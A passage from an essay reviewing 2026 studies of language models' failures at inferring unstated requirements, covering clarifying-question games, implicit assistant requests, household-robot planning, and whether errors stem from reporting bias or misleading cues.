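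*When Contextual Inference Fails* found a similar gap in its block-stacking game. One of the two speakers leaves out a colour or number only when the builder can work it out from the previous step. With the other speaker, inferring the missing detail this way is right for only four of the twelve incomplete instructions. The builder gains 10 points for a correct structure, loses 10 for a wrong one and loses 5 for asking a question. Guessing earns 10 points per incomplete instruction with the first speaker and loses 3.3 on average with the second, while asking always earns 5. The builder therefore scores best by questioning only the second speaker.

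When asked to rate their confidence, the three models, among them GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, gave lower ratings for the unreliable speaker's incomplete instructions than for the reliable speaker's. But in the game, they either asked too many questions regardless of the speaker or guessed when they should have asked.

### Requests that leave out the requirements

People who give instructions to an assistant also leave out things they expect it to know. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 models on 205 such requests in a simulated iPhone. A user might ask the assistant to delete old documents to free up space, assuming it will keep active projects and files with no backup. Another might ask it to forward an email thread to a new vendor, without stating the taken-for-granted norm that it should first remove internal comments about pricing.

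The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 percent of the scenarios. On average, it met 72.7 percent of a scenario's requirements. These numbers are weak evidence of how often assistants fail in ordinary use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter selected for difficulty. A program wrote each scenario and kept revising it until a model failed or the revisions reached a limit. Scenarios stayed in the test only if at least one leading model scored 70 percent or less and at least one other got everything right. This removed every request that all the leading models could handle, however common.

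Both researchers work for Labelbox, which sells data labelling to AI developers and benefits if people believe that models have gaps of this kind. This is a reason to want an independent test with unselected requests, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

Some of the requirements are also not common knowledge. In one scenario, the user wants to share a colleague's AirPods, one earbud each, to listen to a podcast. To pass, the assistant has to switch the sound to mono, correct an off-centre left-right balance, and make sure the podcast is still playing. Many people would forget to switch to mono and wouldn't know the balance was off until one of them couldn't hear properly.

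Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partial failures in which the assistant could have found the missing information. Assistants often acted without looking for it, for instance in the calendar or the current settings. They also turned on a main feature without the settings it depended on, and changed settings without considering whether the change should be temporary. So part of the problem is that the assistants didn't check the situation, and script knowledge can't replace checking. The assistants also couldn't ask the user, as a human helper probably would before deleting anything.

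*TaskGround* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sets similar problems for household robots. In its example, a grandmother says that a storm is blowing rain into her office, that her grandson is about to call, and that she would like her cup and the small table ready in there. She expects the robot to close the window, wipe the table and wash the cup, though she doesn't ask for any of these. The paper's test set, FullHome, has 400 such tasks in simulated homes. A model receives the request and a full description of the house, and has to write out the actions.

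GPT-5 completed 45.5 percent of a group of tasks that depend only on the final result, and 26 percent of a second group that also require intermediate steps in the right order. Li, Feng and colleagues then divided the work into stages, so that the model picked out the relevant objects and listed the goals in order, and a separate program turned the goals into actions. GPT-5's success rates rose to 73.5 and 46 percent. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, went from 0 to 47.5 percent on the first group and from 10 to 29 percent on the second.

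TaskGround uses a fixed set of household rules to fill in omitted steps after listing the goals and before acting on them. For example, a model may put a dirty cup in the dishwasher and turn the machine on without closing the door, and a rule adds the missing step. The researchers wrote these rules before the evaluation, so they supplied some of the unstated steps by hand, as SAM's builders did with the restaurant script in the 1970s.

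Not all the failures came from missing knowledge. Without any help, GPT-5 worked out 78 percent of the hidden goals in the first group of tasks. Its success rate was much lower because a task counted as a failure if a single goal was missing or an action was impossible, such as putting something into a closed container. People also find it hard to write out every action for a robot. Puig and colleagues' workers left steps out of more than a third of their programs.

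### Reporting bias or a tempting cue?

Reporting bias is one possible explanation for the car wash failure. Hardly anyone writes that the car has to be at the car wash, so a model would have little text to learn it from. The other explanation is that the short distance is a misleading cue that determines the model's answer even when this requirement is available to it.

When Li and colleagues added a clause stating the condition to the CORE-100 scenarios, every model was right at least 95 percent of the time. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 80 to 97 percent, and an irrelevant clause of the same length made no difference. We would expect this if the models had failed because the condition was unstated. But the result is also compatible with the distance having misled them as a tempting cue, because a stated condition is itself a prominent cue that competes with the distance.

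Hu, Tong and colleagues gave models a harder test of 500 questions about everyday choices, in which the prompt contains the facts that settle the answer. In one, payroll scans receipts while a toll agency requires the original for a refund, and the person asks what to give payroll. A copy will do, but one of the models chose the original. Gemini 3.1 Pro erred on 3.6 percent of the questions, GPT-5.2 on 8.8 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16.2 percent and DeepSeek V3.2 on 36.4 percent. On 42 percent of the questions, at least one model was wrong.

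These errors can't come only from text leaving out the deciding facts, since the questions state them. Some questions, though, leave the last step to the model. One says that a tester is waiting to check a trailer's brake battery, and the model has to infer that the trailer must be there. GPT wrote the questions, and a few of the answers are debatable. One question counts it as a mistake to speak to a lighting operator during a live show instead of texting.

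Hu, Tong and colleagues explain the errors with a model in which two associations compete. In simplified form:

*P*(tempting answer) ÷ *P*(right answer) ≳ (*π*_s ÷ *π*\*) × (*q*_s ÷ *q*\*)

Here *π*_s is how often the training text contains the tempting association, such as short distances with walking, and *π*\* is how often it contains the right one, such as car washes with driving. The *q* terms are how strongly each association leads to its answer. If the tempting association is a hundred times as common as the right one and the *q* terms are equal, the tempting answer is at least about a hundred times as likely as the right answer.

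In this account, the two explanations are partly the same. People seldom mention driving to a car wash, so reporting bias would make *π*\* small, leaving little to offset the tempting cue. But the formula assumes that the rest of the question doesn't change the balance between the two associations. Qwen3-32B's scores cast doubt on that assumption, since the errand and the distance both changed its odds.

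Hu, Tong and colleagues did not measure how often either association appears in training text, and they say they can't identify frequency as the cause. The closest they came to a test was comparing error rates by the scientists' fame, which they estimated from Wikipedia. If frequency alone misled the models, they should have made more mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, but all of them made fewer. GPT-5.2 on its high setting, for instance, was wrong 8.2 percent of the time in those cases and 13.5 percent in the others. The researchers suggest that specific associations matter, such as a scientist's link to a particular award.

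Reporting bias also can't explain why models apply conditions that are absent. A model that had never learned that couches are too heavy to carry wouldn't refuse to carry a lamp. The steady effect of distance and the higher accuracy with weaker cues also suggest that the tempting cue better explains most of the errors. Reporting bias may be why some conditions do so little to counteract the cue.

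The best evidence that reporting bias plays a part is that the models' errors are concentrated in presence scenarios. People tend to mention conditions when they fail, so there must be many written complaints about closed shops, gas stations that don't fix tires and couches that are too heavy. On CORE-100, the models were right about these kinds of conditions 92 to 100 percent of the time. Almost nobody arrives at a car wash without a car, so complaints about it must be rare, and the models were right about presence only 73 percent of the time.

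But presence questions also tend to ask whether to walk or drive a short distance, and nearness was the most misleading cue in HOB. To separate the effect of the cue from the effect of how often a condition is mentioned, researchers could count mentions of each condition in a model's public training text, then compare the model's accuracy on rarely and frequently mentioned conditions that compete with equally strong cues.
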